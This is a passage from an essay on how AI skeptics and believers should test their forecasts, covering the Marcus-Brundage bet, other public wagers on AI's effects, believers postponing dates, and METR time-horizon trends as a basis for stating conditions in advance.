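Other skeptics accept the results but dispute what Williams calls the superintelligence perspective, which makes three claims: that AI will automate most AI research within a few years, that this will quickly produce systems far more capable than any person, and that such systems will transform the world very soon afterwards. His "responsible" skeptic rejects the timing and scale of these claims but does not call the models parrots or predict that progress is about to stop. Williams argues partly from a low prior, since changes this large and fast are extremely rare. He also admits that none of the arguments on his side is decisive, so responsible skeptics have to allow that the believers may be right, and societies should take that possibility into account.

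A believer may suspect that doubters began to separate AI's abilities from its effects only after AI did things they had said it couldn't do. Dated statements can show whether a particular person did this. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* in April 2025, before the olympiad medals and well before the proofs of 2026. *2025 in AI predictions* quotes their view that transformative effects on the economy and society will be slow, "on the timescale of decades". They made the distinction before the medals and proofs, so it wasn't a retreat. The same list includes a 2025 forecast by the researcher Matthew Barnett that events would seem to match the fast scenario *AI 2027* until about 2029, but that US economic growth would not exceed 15% in any year up to then.

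Williams counts the psychologist Steven Pinker among the responsible sceptics. Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, accuses him of having found it implausible, at each new GPT model since 2019, that AI would become more intelligent than it already was. Alexander wrote this during a quarrel, after challenging Pinker to a public debate. Pinker himself argues that intelligence isn't a single quantity, that every system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that all systems are limited by what they can learn from observation and experiment. AI could improve steadily even if all of this is true. If Pinker also expected AI to stop improving at each stage, he was wrong about that, and people should judge the two positions separately.

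Narayanan and Kapoor predicted the lack of disruptive change that puzzles Hanania. But it is only weak evidence for their view so far, because most people who expect a transformation expect it in 2027 or later and also predicted a fairly normal 2026.

People should give up a claim that the evidence has refuted, and they can keep another that it hasn't. But it is suspicious when someone loses their main reason for a conclusion and remains just as confident in it. Suppose someone was 90% sure in 2022 that AI would not change office work, mainly because it could not reason. They now accept that it can reason but are still 90% sure, because companies are slow to adopt new tools. If slow adoption was not among their reasons in 2022, they need to explain why. If it was, losing their main reason should still have lowered their confidence somewhat.

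### Stating the terms in advance

The best protection against both faults is to say beforehand what would count. On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, agreed on a bet. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, list ten tasks:

- follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes;
- read a new novel and answer questions that go beyond the literal text;
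- write short biographies and obituaries of New York Times quality without inventing facts;
- learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours and solve original puzzles in it;
- write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases;
- write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description;
- write Pulitzer-calibre books with little or no human help;
- write Oscar-calibre screenplays with little or no human help;
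- make Nobel-calibre discoveries with little or no human help;
- translate mathematical proofs from ordinary papers into a form that a computer can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If not, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. A panel that both accept will decide. Developers may not use a completely separate system for every task, but they may adapt a system at modest cost, for example $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work per task. After the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns about the last task, Marcus and Brundage clarified that the AI must translate 20 out of 20 papers from different fields, all of which build on mathematics already in formal libraries.

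At these odds, Brundage breaks even if his chance of winning is 20,000/22,000, or about 91%, so the bet shows that he was very confident at the time. It shows much less about Marcus, for whom it was a good bet if his own chance of winning was above about 9%. Both have promised to give their full amounts to charity whoever wins, so the loser gives up the choice of charity and some reputation but no extra money. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* put Marcus's chance at 83% in January 2025.

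Marcus (2025) predicted that no single system would solve more than four of the tasks by the end of that year. At the end of the year, Marcus counted this as correct in *Six or seven predictions for AI 2026* and thought that perhaps AI had solved none of them. *2025 in AI predictions* agreed, and credited AI with reading comprehension at most.

AI has since advanced on several of the tasks, but the bet is still undecided, with another year to run. The Riemann proof shows that Claude can write enormous amounts of checkable mathematics. Translating 20 papers by other people is a different task, though probably not a harder one. Whether the proof counts toward the discovery task depends on whether the judges treat mathematics as science and how they view Alpöge's part in it. Astra's success is relevant to the video game task. Marcus responded to it by asking about more open-ended problems, which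 was consistent with his list, since that had already required AI to handle almost any new video game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reported in July that models that repeatedly played a complex board game showed little evidence of learning from experience.

Writing is the main obstacle for Brundage. Zvi, who follows AI closely and is usually impressed by its progress, wrote in *AI #196* in late November 2026 that AI remains "remarkably bad" at it. If AI fails at both the books and the screenplays, it has to succeed at all eight other tasks. Even if AI had a 90% chance at each and the successes were independent, Brundage would have only a 43% chance of winning. Believers use the same calculation against skeptics, and it has the same weak point here. If one general advance makes AI better at everything, the eight successes will tend to occur together, and his chances are higher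 than 43%.

Other skeptics have bet on the effects of AI. In February 2026, deBoer proposed terms for a three-year bet in *I'm Offering Scott Alexander a Wager About AI's Effects*, after complaining that people keep telling him what AI will do instead of showing him what it does. *zeshen's Shortform* repeats some of the conditions, including that the top 1% must receive less than 35% of income and that the median household income must not fall by more than 40% relative to the mean. Anyone can check such figures, but they are a poor test of capability. deBoer could still win if AI learned to do most office work but employers were slow to use it. The thresholds are also so extreme that AI could cause a major upheaval without crossing them.

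In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt bet Marcus (a different Marcus) $5,000 against $25,000 that the market would crash by the end of 2026, and they defined a crash with numerical conditions. At those odds, the bet was worth taking if Remmelt thought a crash was more than about 17% likely. Anthropic's revenue grew so fast that by early 2026 Marcus claimed to have won and asked for payment. A skeptic who had predicted only that the AI bubble would burst, without a date or conditions, could still say that it will.

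### What would slow a believer down

Believers can also change the test, most easily by moving the date. *2025 in AI predictions* records that Elon Musk said in 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single person in 2025. In 2025, he said that superintelligence might arrive that year, and otherwise "next year for sure". The programmer Victor Taelin was willing in 2024 to bet up to $100,000 that his company would have AGI by the end of 2025, and in 2025 he thought it more likely than not in 2026. One postponement is an ordinary error, but a forecaster who keeps moving the date and stays just as confident isn't learning from the failed predictions.

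Many believers respond to disappointing evidence. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* describes how experts moved their dates for AGI later during 2025 and then earlier again as new evidence came in. The programmer Andrej Karpathy, who is more cautious than most, called AI agents "slop" in October 2025 and "alien tools" two months later. These reversals would be easier to evaluate if people had said beforehand which results would change their views, and by how much.

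A believer can use the measured trends to state such a condition. METR put the best time horizon at about 40 hours in September 2026. If it keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will be about 400 hours in September 2027, but at the older rate of one doubling every seven months it will be about 130. A measurement of 130 hours, with the same margin of error as METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, would favour the slower rate by nearly 5 to 1. Believers whose forecasts depend on the faster rate should be prepared to forecast later dates after such a result. If they would instead blame the tasks or the harness, they should say now what they would expect to see if that explanation were right.

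*Hurtling through 2026* (2026) has a good format for such commitments. It names an easier and a harder task in each of five fields, including video games and mathematics. It gives AI about an 80% chance of managing each easier task by the end of 2026, and about a 20% chance for each harder one. One of the easier tasks is playing Pokémon as well as a typical ten-year-old. If these probabilities are right and the fields are independent, there is less than a 1% chance that AI will manage at most one of the five easier tasks, and the same chance that it will manage four or more of the harder ones. The first outcome would be a strong reason to expect slower progress, and the second a strong reason to expect faster progress.
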